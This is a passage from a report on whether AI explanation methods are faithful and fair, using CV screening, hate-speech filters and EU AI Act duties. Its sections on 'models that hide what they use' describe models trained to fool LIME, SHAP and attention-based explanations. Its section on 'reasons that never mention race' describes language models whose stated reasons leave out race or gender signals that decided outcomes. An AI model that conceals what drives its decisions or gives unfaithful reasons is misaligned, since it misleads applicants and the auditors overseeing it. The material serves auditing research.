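A more basic objection to all attributions is that they may not be informative. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might behave, and proves that many popular methods fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complex. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative in this sense if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

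The −0.09 therefore describes only this version of the CV. It does not follow that part-time work lowers other people's scores, or that it would still lower this woman's score after she adds a training course, though readers naturally assume both. Attributions can still be useful despite the proof, but someone has to test how far they apply to other texts.

The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in October 2026 are meant to report the result of such tests. One example is for a person whom a bank refused a loan for lack of savings. The card says that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would have changed the decision (the data are old). It then adds what the applicant may conclude:

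- More than 100 marks would also be enough, as long as she does not open a current account.
- Her housing and other loans make no difference.
- A change of job or in the number of her dependants might alter the result.
- Applicants under 26.5 with similar finances would get the same advice.

A second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP to examine a prediction of heart disease. It compares the patient with the 50 most similar patients and shows how the prediction changes when only age varies. This shows the doctor when the SHAP plot is misleading, because the SHAP value for age can rise with age while a particular patient's predicted risk falls. This can happen because a change in age also changes the contributions of other features, and those changes may outweigh the change in age's own contribution.

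The researchers built both cards for tables of features and have not yet tested them on users. A bank can check every amount of savings between 0 and 1,000 marks, but text is harder because there is no such range between "part-time" and "full-time", and no obvious set of the 50 nearest CVs. A card for the CV classifier would have to rely on realistic edits. It might show that the applicant would have scored above 0.50 in 36 of 40 rewritten versions without part-time work, and that the other four also left out her most recent job. This would be weaker than the guarantee on the loan card, because the classifier could treat an untested 41st version differently, but the applicant would learn much more from it than from "−0.09".

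### Why organisations struggle to use these methods

Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed were dissatisfied with their explanation methods, which suggests that few organisations are close to producing such cards. Of the 15 people interviewed between December 2023 and September 2024, eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient methods.

Some of the difficulties were practical. Generating explanations took so much memory and time that it slowed live systems, and the usual methods became infeasible for large language models. Developers had stopped maintaining some of the software libraries. Models that are easy to explain by design often performed worse, which the interviewees minded most in medicine and law, where they needed both explainability and good performance. Other interviewees found that clients could not understand explanations that made sense to engineers,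 and some lacked the medical knowledge to judge an explanation of a medical text.

Interviewees often found explanations hard to evaluate, because they had no agreed measures or benchmarks for comparing methods and few datasets in which people had marked the reasons for a decision. They were also unsure what laws such as the AI Act required of them, and wanted a precise list. The interviews predate most of the 2026 research, but better tests do not remove the need for such datasets. Good explanations were also harder to get for languages other than English. A company that sells its CV classifier in Germany would therefore probably have to pay German-speaking recruiters to mark the reasons in a sample of real CVs, and then run the deletion and rewording tests on the same sample.

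## Whether explanations expose discrimination, and whether improving one improves the other

A deletion test can confirm that part-time work lowered an applicant's score, but finding out whether the classifier treats women worse than men requires comparing many applicants. Even so, researchers have often assumed that explanations make discrimination visible and that a model with good explanations is easier to make fair.

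In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) looked for work that connects explanation with fairness. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, for papers that cited a common explanation method and contained "fair", "fairness" or "bias". Many papers gave unfairness as a motivation, but only a handful used explanations to investigate it. All of these used attributions, and all but one did so only to illustrate a bias on a few examples. Including studies from elsewhere, the final list has only seven entries, nearly all on hate speech.

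Balkır and colleagues think one reason is that the two fields mean different things by fairness. Fairness researchers mostly measure outcomes, such as whether a CV sorter accepts the same share of each group. Explanations are about the process, such as whether the sorter relies on skills or on names and pronouns. American law draws a related distinction between disparate impact and disparate treatment, which roughly correspond to indirect and direct discrimination.

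A practical obstacle is also that an attribution explains only one text, so the assessor has to choose which texts to examine, and one who has never thought about career breaks may not choose a CV that contains one. The assessor also has to recognise the bias when it appears. If a hate-speech filter wrongly flags people for using a slur that their own group has reclaimed, the highlighted slur will look like a good reason to anyone who doesn't know that usage. A recruiter could likewise see a highlighted "part-time, 2019 to 2022" as a good reason.

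### Biographies and human rights cases

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained models for one aim at a time and then measured both. They used two English datasets:

- **BIOS** contains short biographies. The model has to guess which of five medical occupations the person has. The experiment used 10,000 biographies, in which 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men.
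- **ECtHR** contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model reads the facts and predicts which of five articles of the human rights convention the state violated. The experiment used 4,500 cases and compared those against Eastern European states, about 80% of the total, with the rest.

All the models were versions of RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019. One was an ordinary baseline. Five each used a different method meant to make them fairer: copying examples of rare combinations such as male nurses, replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones, giving extra weight to the group with the worst results, and two penalties for overconfident predictions. The last three selected a rationale and classified the text from that alone.

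The table shows the most informative results. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one score out of 100, averaged here over the occupations or articles. Agreement is the percentage of the reference rationale that also appears in the model's explanation. Because of rounding, the gaps can differ by 0.1 from the differences between the scores beside them.

| Method | BIOS: F1 for men / women | Gap | Agreement | ECtHR: F1 for Eastern Europe / rest | Gap | Agreement |
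|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.5 / 87.5 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 83.1 / 83.3 | 0.2 | 48.8 |
| Neutral names and gender words | 82.5 / 86.8 | 4.2 | 48.7 | – | – | – |
| Overconfidence penalty (spectral decoupling) | 85.6 / 86.6 | 1.0 | 49.4 | 84.2 / 87.1 | 2.9 | 49.9 |
| Rationale, basic version | 82.2 / 83.9 | 1.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 / 81.3 | 0.6 | 57.1 |
| Rationale, with a check on the unselected words | 81.8 / 85.0 | 3.1 | 44.3 | 83.3 / 80.8 | 2.5 | 54.0 |
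| Rationale, guided by attention | 82.4 / 85.4 | 3.0 | 50.7 | 82.6 / 83.4 | 0.8 | 50.9 |

The neutral-words method has no result for the court cases because places and organisations mentioned throughout the text reveal the state, and there is no simple way to remove them all.

On the biographies, training on neutral words reduced the gender information in the model's internal vectors but did not make it perform more equally for men and women. Brandl and colleagues tested how accurately a separate classifier could guess a person's gender from each model's vectors. Its accuracy was 93.2% for the baseline but only 65.4% for the model trained on neutral words. Yet that model had the widest performance gap between men and women of all the models, at 4.2 points. For the model with the narrowest gap, 1.0 point, the classifier's accuracy was 96.0%.

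The test-set result is not enough to conclude that removing gender words makes a classifier less fair, because it reverses on other data. In the appendix, the same method cut the gap from 4.7 points to 1.0 on the biographies set aside for choosing between model versions. The baseline also did better for men on those biographies but better for women on the test set. Each set has only 1,000 biographies. If the test set has the same mix as the training set, it contains about 19 male nurses and 24 female surgeons. Averaging over occupations gives these few people so much weight that one more mistake about a male nurse would move the men's average by roughly half a point.

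A second experiment used an extreme training set in which all nurses and psychologists were women and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. The baseline scored 0 on male nurses and 14.8 on female surgeons. Replacing gender words with neutral ones raised these scores to 61.5 and 69.1. Attributions exposed the bias clearly: "he" counted against a prediction of nurse, and "she" counted against a prediction of surgeon. After the replacement, the top words for nurses were "nurse" and "nursing". When a model depends heavily on explicit gender words, attributions can reveal the problem and replacing the words can largely fix it, but the bias in the ordinary biographies had no such simple cause.

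The methods that select rationales had mixed results even as explanations. On the court cases, they raised agreement with the reference rationales from 48.8 to as much as 57.1. However, software had extracted those reference rationales, so the improvement does not show that a lawyer would find the new explanations more convincing. On the biographies, people had marked the reference rationales, though only for 100 of them, and all three methods lowered agreement.

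Brandl and colleagues also report that faithfulness fell with all three, but this is weak evidence. They calculated it with a separate, larger model so that every method was scored the same way. The score therefore shows whether the chosen words would be enough for that larger model, not whether the original model used them.

### What "orthogonal" means here

Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are "orthogonal", meaning that improving a model's explanations does not make the model fairer, or vice versa.

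They support this partly by claiming that every rationale method widened the gap between groups on both datasets. But their own table shows one exception. The basic version narrowed the gap on the biographies from 2.0 to 1.7 points, because the men's score fell by 3.3 points and the women's by 3.6. The lower of the two groups' scores did fall with every rationale method on both datasets.

The data are also too limited to show that the two aims are independent. If they were, a model's agreement score would not help predict its score for the worse-served group. The correlation between these scores is about 0.49 across all nine models on the biographies and about −0.54 across the eight on the court cases. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly −0.26 to 0.87 and −0.90 to 0.26. No method improved both scores on both datasets, but a real connection could easily have gone unnoticed.

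The two groups in each dataset are also crude, and nobody asked people whether the rationales were useful. For the CV classifier, the results show only that a vendor cannot use good explanations as evidence of fairness, or a small gap between groups as evidence that the explanations are good.

### Sixteen ways of explaining a hate-speech filter

Wang and colleagues studied the connection more directly. They applied 16 attribution variants to encoders and small language models that detect hate speech, and asked whether attributions could be used to flag biased predictions, pick the fairest model, and make a model fairer during training.

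To flag biased predictions, they looked only at words in each comment naming a race, gender or religion. They took the largest attribution among those words and correlated it with the result of a substitution test on the same comment. The table shows the correlations for race in one dataset, along with each method's comprehensiveness on BERT.

| Attribution method | Correlation with bias, BERT | Correlation with bias, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
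|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring plus and minus signs | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Gradients, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| DecompX, which tracks each word through the layers | 0.40 | – | 16.08 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |
| Gradients, averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

The better methods helped identify biased predictions. When Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B according to gradient size, the top half had an average substitution score of 5.02 and the bottom half 0.09, where a higher score means more bias. Prompting Qwen3-4B to judge its own predictions worked far worse. It flagged 86 as influenced by stereotypes, and those were less biased on average than the rest (0.065 compared with 2.59). GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better on the same predictions. It flagged 399, with an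 average score of 4.42 compared with 2.35 for the rest, but still missed most of the bias that the gradients found.

The table suggests that choosing an explanation tool for its faithfulness may not give you the one that best detects bias. DecompX had the best comprehensiveness but was mediocre at detecting bias, and the best detector had almost the worst comprehensiveness. SHAP, which Sovrano and colleagues ranked first for Article 86, was almost useless for detecting bias in the language model. Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests cover every word in the text, whereas detecting bias depends on a few. A tool can explain a CV's score well overall but be poor at explaining the effect of the one word that matters in a discrimination case.

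How easy an explanation was to interpret did not indicate how well it revealed bias either. In a small trial, six people used explanations of 48 comments to rate how far racial bias had influenced each prediction. With occlusion, ignoring the signs, their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the substitution scores, compared with only 0.12 for the method they found easiest to interpret.

Using attributions this way is somewhat circular. An attribution estimates how much the identity words matter, while the substitution test changes those same words and measures the effect. A tester who has the list of words can run the substitution test directly. Attributions are still convenient where a convincing swap is hard to write, as it is in German.

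The larger limitation is that Wang and colleagues looked only at explicit identity words. Detection worked almost as well when they cut the list of gender words from 222 for each sex to a few pronouns, but pronouns are still explicit. They did not test proxies, and the substitution test they used to measure bias could not have detected one.

### Choosing a fair model and training one

For their second question, Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each encoder and four ways of prompting each language model. They ranked the versions by how strongly each relied on identity words in one set of comments, then checked whether this ranking predicted which version would do best on the substitution test in another set. No attribution method predicted the best version as consistently as running the substitution test on the first set, which often took less computation as well. For the language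 models, the substitution test gave exactly the same ranking on both sets. Training a model to be less biased can change the distribution of its attributions, so comparing attributions between models is less reliable than comparing them within one model.

None of the measures they tried predicted gaps between groups better than chance, not even the most obvious one, the gap in the first set of comments. The likeliest explanation is that gaps measured on small samples are unstable, since those sets contained only 200 to 500 comments. This would also fit the reversed results on the biographies. An employer that compares three CV screeners on a few hundred CVs may therefore do no better than choosing at random.

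Attributions were more helpful during training. A model normally learns by reducing its prediction errors, which a formula called the loss adds up. Wang and colleagues added a second term:

*L* = *L*(task) + α × *L*(debias)

*L*(task) is the ordinary error, and *L*(debias) is the average attribution on the identity words. The number α sets how heavily the model is penalized for relying on those words. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, accuracy may suffer. For most methods, the researchers tried values from 0.01 to 100 and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on separate data.

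The penalty consistently narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but other measures could get worse. In one version for BERT, the false negative gap between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell by one point. In the model selected for equal false positive rates, the gap in those rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points. The best result for each measure came from a separately selected model, so a provider could not expect to get them all in a single product.

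### Models that hide what they use

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, had already used a very similar penalty to retrain models on tables of personal data, such as credit and criminal records, so that a sensitive feature like gender would appear unimportant. This worked on all six explanation methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, with little loss of accuracy. Some gaps between groups shrank and others grew, so the models did not become consistently fairer.

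Their simplest example involves no deception. A model judges five people using one ordinary feature and ignores their age. Both older people who deserve a good result get one, but the only young person who deserves one does not. An attribution of zero for age would be correct despite this disparity. A CV classifier that ignores "she" but penalises career breaks has the same problem. An explanation that shows no reliance on sex can help to rebut a claim of direct discrimination, but it provides almost no evidence about indirect discrimination.

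Wang and colleagues attribute their better results with the same kind of penalty to how they chose α. Dimanov and colleagues looked for accuracy and low attributions, whereas Wang and colleagues also checked fairness and kept the settings that improved it. That explanation seems right, because the penalty pushes a model to rely less on certain words but doesn't determine what it relies on instead. Only measuring outcomes can show whether the replacement is any better.

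Other researchers have deliberately built models that mislead people who inspect them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, targeted the two methods that the practitioners interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues used most. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did the same for attention weights. They selected BIOS biographies in which gender was a strong clue to whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician, and trained models to tell the two apart. Some of the models learned to put very little attention on words like "Ms." while still using them.

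Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students the biographies, highlighting the words that the attention weights marked as most influential. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the weights were ordinary and none when they were manipulated, although the models were equally accurate and all relied on gender. They found the false highlights nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, rating them 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. Three students is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

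Wang and colleagues partly address this worry by repeating their first test on BERT models that they had trained with the attribution penalty. Occlusion and most of the methods based on gradient size still flagged biased predictions about race. Attention became much less reliable, especially when the training had penalised attention. But they had trained these models to be fairer, not to fool an auditor, and a dishonest provider could target whatever method it expected the auditor to use. An auditor is safer with a method that the provider did not use in training, and safer still if a substitution test confirms the result.

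### Reasons that never mention race

A language model can produce a misleading explanation without anyone training it to. Karvonen and Marks, who found that details about the employer brought out racial gaps in CV screening, also examined the reasons Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave in conditions where interview rates clearly differed by race or gender. They searched the reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and found none that mentioned race or gender.

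They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which reasons at length before answering, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, changing only the signs of race or gender reversed the decision. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor in these decisions. Some of the reversals may have been random, but chance cannot explain the whole gap. An employer that gave applicants these reasons under Article 86 would omit a factor that decided some of their cases.

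These models have since been replaced, and later ones may reveal more about how they reach decisions. But the explanation that Karvonen and Marks suggest is not specific to the older models. To solve a hard mathematical problem, a model has to work through the steps, so its written reasoning has to contain much of the real process. When screening a CV, however, it can reach its answer without the written steps, and almost any CV contains enough material for a respectable justification afterwards.

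Requiring reasons did not reliably improve the decisions either. With one company's details in the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning made the racial gap disappear. The gap returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates.

What did work was changing the models' internal vectors. Karvonen and Marks compared the average vectors for texts about Black and white people, and likewise for women and men, to find the direction in which each pair differed. They then adjusted every vector *v* while the model was reading a CV:

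*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *u* is the direction for race or gender, *v* · *u* is the vector's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment moves every CV's vector to that midpoint along *u* and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. In four open-weight models, it cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every condition and usually below 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

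The method also exposed a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The adjustment, which the researchers had derived from a separate set of texts, shrank this college effect as well. That is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and were not responding just to its prestige or region.

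This is the clearest example in these studies of how understanding a model can help make it fairer, but the method does not give a rejected applicant an explanation. It also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a language model through an interface could not use it.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Brandl and colleagues made gender harder to read from a model and saw no reliable improvement in fairness, while Karvonen and Marks did something similar and saw a large one. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Karvonen and Marks compared CVs that were identical except for the signs of race or gender, so any difference in treatment had to come from those signs, and neutralising them was likely to help. Brandl and colleagues compared real men with real women, whose biographies differ in many other ways, and using neutral pronouns doesn't correct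 for a training set with very few male nurses.

The same distinction explains the mixed results on hate speech. Attributions on identity words tracked the substitution test, which depends on those words, but not the gaps between groups, which have many other causes. Explanations are therefore better suited to finding direct discrimination through explicit words than indirect discrimination, where they can at most suggest what to count. An attribution can show that a career break lowered one applicant's score by 0.07, but someone has to count the breaks to find that the same penalty falls on four times as many women as men.

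The training results differ because the researchers rewarded different things. The rationale methods reward a model for selecting words that help it predict the right answer, so if "she" helps to predict "nurse", nothing discourages the model from selecting it. Wang and colleagues' penalty discourages such words. Better explanations do not make a model fairer by themselves, but a developer can use them to remove a kind of unfairness that someone has already identified.

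Suppose the software company applies this penalty to names, pronouns and gendered job titles in its care-manager classifier. That might fix most of the decisions that changed in the substitution test, but the gap in selection rates would hardly narrow. If the company also penalised "career break" and "part-time", the classifier might learn to use the missing years between two jobs instead, which no list of words would catch. The career break would still be keeping the applicant from an interview, but her explanation would no longer mention it, so she would have lost her best evidence.

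## Checking that explanations are equally good for every group

A company can test its decisions and its explanations separately and still miss that the explanations are false more often for one group. Suppose the care-manager classifier now recommends women and men at equal rates, and 73% of the explanations it gives rejected applicants pass a deletion test. The pass rate could still be 84% for men and 62% for women, in which case far more women than men would get a false reason.

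Unequal explanations can also lead to unequal decisions. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name and the patient's postcode. The explanations for men reveal this, so doctors use their own judgement. The explanations for women list fever and heart rate instead, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women. Similarly, a recruiter who sees a false but legitimate-sounding reason for a low score is less likely to overrule the score.

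### What to compare

An assessor can compare at least five qualities of an explanation across groups.

| Quality | Possible measure | What a gap could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Share of explanations that pass a deletion test | The stated reason is false more often for women |
| Stability | How much the explanation changes after a slight rewording | Small edits change the reason more often for older applicants |
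| Length and specificity | Number of separate reasons, and whether they point to entries in the CV | Some applicants read "no course since 2019", others "limited experience" |
| Tone | Balance of positive and negative words | One group gets encouragement, another gets warnings |
| Usefulness | Share of explanations that name something the applicant can change | Men hear about a missing course, women about a past career break |

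For any of these measures, the gap is:

gap = highest group average − lowest group average

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) uses this formula for hate-speech classifiers. In the CV example, the gap in faithfulness is 84 − 62 = 22 points. If the company tested 100 rejected women and 100 rejected men, the 95% interval is about 10 to 34 points. A vendor might instead report the largest distance from the overall average, a measure described in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024). That would be only 11 points for the same results.

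Some measures can differ between groups without showing which group is worse off. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, asked seven language models the same questions in standard American English and in African American English. The explanations were about equally long, but those for African American English scored 5 to 11 points higher on a 100-point scale of reading ease. Someone has to read the explanations to tell whether the models oversimplified or wrote something more people could use.

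### The same decision with a different name

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) tested how language models justify a decision given in the prompt. Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios, 20 each on hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these. Five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) explained the decision in both versions, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. Software compared each pair on eight measures.

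| Measure | Average difference | Median difference | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 29.9 | 13.5 | 0.46 |
| Separate reasons | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| Tone, from −1 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Density of hedging words | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.81 |
| Reading level, in US school grades | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.59 |
| Density of technical terms | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.77 |
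| Change in the explanation when the decision is reversed | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

The figures cannot support Veldanda's conclusion that all eight measures show significant disparities, because they are absolute differences. A longer explanation for a woman and a longer one for a man both count as disparity instead of cancelling out. Changing a single word in a prompt can change a language model's phrasing, so a model with no preference between groups would also show disparities on these measures.

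The effect sizes have the same flaw. Veldanda divides the average absolute difference by its standard deviation. If the differences were pure, normally distributed noise, this would give 0.80/0.60, or about 1.3, which is higher than any value in the table. The study lacks a control pair of names from the same group, such as "Anna" and "Julia", which would show how much explanations vary when the group stays the same.

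The signed differences, which show which group got more, are better evidence. Only 4 of 25 were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. Women got 17 more words than men on average, and slightly more reasons. Muslims got about 1.5 fewer reasons than Christians, in somewhat harder language, but there were only 40 pairs for religion. These results justify a larger study but do not show that minorities generally get worse explanations.

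Qwen3 had the largest differences in length, averaging 74 words. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for another. The study's limit of 512 tokens per response could have caused this. Any visible reasoning was removed before the explanation was measured, but if it counted towards the limit, long reasoning would have left little room for the explanation, whatever the name.

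Veldanda also tried instructing Qwen3 and GPT-OSS either to ignore personal characteristics or to explain every decision with equal detail and respect. Both instructions reduced the disparity in the table's last measure by 78% to 95%, but he notes that the models might have done this by writing equally generic explanations for everyone. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, hedging or language.

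### When the cases differ too

Explanations should differ when applicants are rejected for different reasons. A woman rejected for a career break and a man rejected for a missing qualification should not get the same letter, but both letters should be true, specific and understandable.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, show how to separate the effect of a person's group from the effect of the other details of their case. They had five language models turn SHAP values into plain-language explanations of unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school places, using tabular data rather than text. Each model wrote explanations with the person's group disclosed, withheld and swapped for another. If an explanation changes when only the group label is swapped, the label caused the change. Any gap between groups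 that remains when the label is withheld comes from something else in their profiles.

The errors in faithfulness came mainly from the employees' profiles. In the promotion data, one to five years' experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. It seems to have treated more experience as better. More women than men had one to five years' experience (53% against 26%), so the model correctly described whether the most important factor counted for or against the employee less often for women (37%) than for men (70%).

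The group label had more effect on what else the explanations covered. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school rejections, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their share to 10%. The disclaimers were meant to reassure applicants, but they used up part of a 250-word limit and left less room for details of the applicant's own case. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 15% of the secondary factors when the model was given their race, compared with 28% when it was not.

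Only the two most expensive models showed no significant gap between groups, and only when group information was withheld. With 100 people per dataset, small gaps could have gone unnoticed. Withholding group information is harder with a CV, which reveals sex throughout the text. The software company could give the language model only the few entries that affected the score, but one of those might still reveal sex, such as "maternity leave".

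For the 22-point gap in the CV example, suppose the company uses occlusion, which can miss a reason that appears twice. More of the women than the men mention part-time work in both their introduction and their list of jobs.

| Explanations that pass the deletion test | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Reason appears once | 38 of 40 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Reason appears twice | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
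| All | 62 of 100 (62%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |

The tool works equally well for women and men whose CVs are alike in this respect, so differences between women's and men's CVs explain the whole gap. These differences do not excuse the gap, because 38 women and only 16 men would still get a false reason. The breakdown shows the company how to fix the problem, in this case by deleting all mentions of a reason together.

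When a person or a language model judges two explanations side by side, the order of the explanations should also be random. Vohra and Ravikiran found that listing a candidate first moved language models' rankings by about as much as any demographic effect, or more.

### Measurements on classifiers

Earlier research on tables of personal data found such gaps. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports differences of up to 7% between groups, hidden by the overall average, in how accurately explanations reproduced a model's predictions.

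The broadest test on text is *Gender Bias in Explainability* by Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), who applied six attribution methods to five small language models and measured the explanations' faithfulness, stability and simplicity. In 72% of 5,040 runs, explanations for texts about women and men differed significantly, and in 55% the effect size was at least 0.2. Gaps appeared even where the models' performance did not differ significantly between the two groups.

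However, in well over half of those runs, the model's task was to identify the gender in a sentence. The gendered word was the answer, so the explanations depended on it far more than they would in a CV screener. Gaps were less common when the models predicted reoffending from criminal records rewritten as text. On that task, the largest model, RoBERTa-large, showed no significant gap in stability in any of its 30 runs.

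Talukdar and colleagues measured how well explanations of hate-speech classifications matched the words people had marked, and compared the results by the group each post targeted. With a gradient method, they report gaps of 0.08 for BERT and 0.06 for RoBERTa on a scale from 0 to 1, although BERT's group scores imply 0.11. With SHAP, the gaps were 0.07 and 0.05, and the differences between groups were not significant. Training RoBERTa to match the marked words, and to hide which group a post was about, reduced its gaps to 0.03 and 0.02. These gaps measure how plausible the explanations are to people, so smaller gaps do not show that the explanations are equally faithful to the model.

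The choice of people who mark the words can also create a gap between groups. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked people of different ages and ethnic groups to mark the words that explained their answers. They found that explanations from 16 models generally matched the choices of older and white participants best on reviews, but found no large differences on common-sense questions. A company that uses recruiters' marks to test its explanations should therefore choose a varied group of recruiters.

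### Five axioms and one CV

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey from May 2026, propose a general standard. Among people who are alike in everything relevant to the task, explanations should not depend on their group. They derive five axioms:

1. **Process consistency.** Similar people from different groups get similar explanations.
2. **Counterfactual stability.** A person's explanation stays about the same if only their group changes.
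3. **Distributional parity.** The overall pattern of explanations is the same in every group.
4. **Actionability symmetry.** Acting on an explanation costs people in each group about the same on average.
5. **Epistemic accessibility.** People in every group can understand, contest and act on their explanations.

The second axiom is easy to test on the rejected woman's CV. It scored 0.44, and deleting the part-time entry raised the score to 0.53, so the entry contributed −0.09. The tester rewrites the CV as a man's, including the job titles. Suppose this version scores 0.48, and deleting the same entry again gives 0.53. The entry now contributes −0.05, so the explanation fails the axiom. Both contributions are accurate, and they differ because the classifier penalises part-time work more in a woman's CV. A tool that reported −0.09 for both versions would satisfy the axiom, but its explanation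 of the man's score would be false. The assessor therefore needs to check faithfulness on both versions before deciding what to repair.

The third axiom has a similar weakness. If the classifier penalises career breaks and more women take them, truthful explanations will mention breaks more often for women. This difference is a useful warning of indirect discrimination, and forcing the explanations to match would hide it.

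Popoola and Sheppard write that no existing metric captures the fifth axiom, but Nguyen, Xu and colleagues had already tested part of it on people in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023). They gave explanations of possible anti-Asian hate speech to Asian and non-Asian participants acting as moderators, and measured accuracy, discomfort, stereotyping and workload. They found less evidence of unequal effects from highlighted words than from counterfactual texts. For the CV classifier, the company could show explanations to people of different ages and first languages, ask them what would have changed the decision, and compare how many in each group answer correctly.

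### Whether a gap breaks the law

Article 86 gives each affected person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation but has no rule about differences between groups. A woman who gets a false or empty explanation can therefore complain even if men's explanations are just as bad. A difference in length or tone between groups does not breach Article 86 if everyone's explanation is clear and meaningful. But if 38% of women's explanations give a false reason, the employer is probably denying many of them the explanation they are entitled to, and it cannot use the lower error rate for men as a defence.

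The gap might also be discrimination in itself. If changing only the name makes an explanation vaguer, that looks like direct discrimination. If a neutral tool gives false reasons to more women because of how their CVs are written, the better argument is indirect discrimination. The employer would then have to justify using the tool, which would be hard if a more reliable one were available at modest cost.

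Both arguments depend on whether explaining a rejection is part of the access to employment that the equality directives protect. An employer could argue that the decision has already been made and that a slightly worse letter does little harm. The applicant could answer that she needs accurate reasons to contest the rejection or apply again, and that a false explanation may deprive her of evidence for a discrimination claim. Her argument seems stronger when the reasons are false than when the tone is colder. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

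The provider's duty is less clear. Article 13 covers information for deployers, although Veldanda treats it as a duty to justify decisions to the people affected. The article does not specify whether the group performance figures in the instructions for use must include the quality of explanations, so an employer that wants figures on explanation quality for each group should ask for them in the contract.

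## Assessing both duties in one procedure

Testing for both duties together takes little more work than testing for each separately, because both kinds of test can use many of the same CVs and scores. Joint testing also catches faults that separate tests would miss, such as false reasons given to women more often than to men. The AI Act does not prescribe a joint test, but much of the evidence it requires for both duties goes into the same documents.

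### Where the two duties already meet

The instructions for use are one of these documents. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 13(3)(b) lists features that help explain an output (item iv) and performance for particular groups (item v), but does not connect the two.

The technical documentation under Annex IV must include metrics on discriminatory impacts, signed and dated test reports, and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. An inspector who obtains this documentation therefore has evidence on both duties and can notice, for example, that the company tested its explanations in only one language.

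Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to a duty to assess both together. When a provider chooses measures against a risk, it must consider the "effects and possible interaction resulting from the combined application of the requirements" in that section of the Act. Those requirements include the rules on bias, transparency and human oversight, so the provider must consider whether a measure against bias makes explanations less truthful. But the Act requires only "due consideration", and a provider might meet that standard with a page of reasoning. Article 86 is also outside that section, so the explanation owed to the applicant is considered only indirectly.

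A stricter paragraph of Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand, so it cannot decide how large a gap is acceptable after seeing the results.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. These deployers must describe the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to those groups, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

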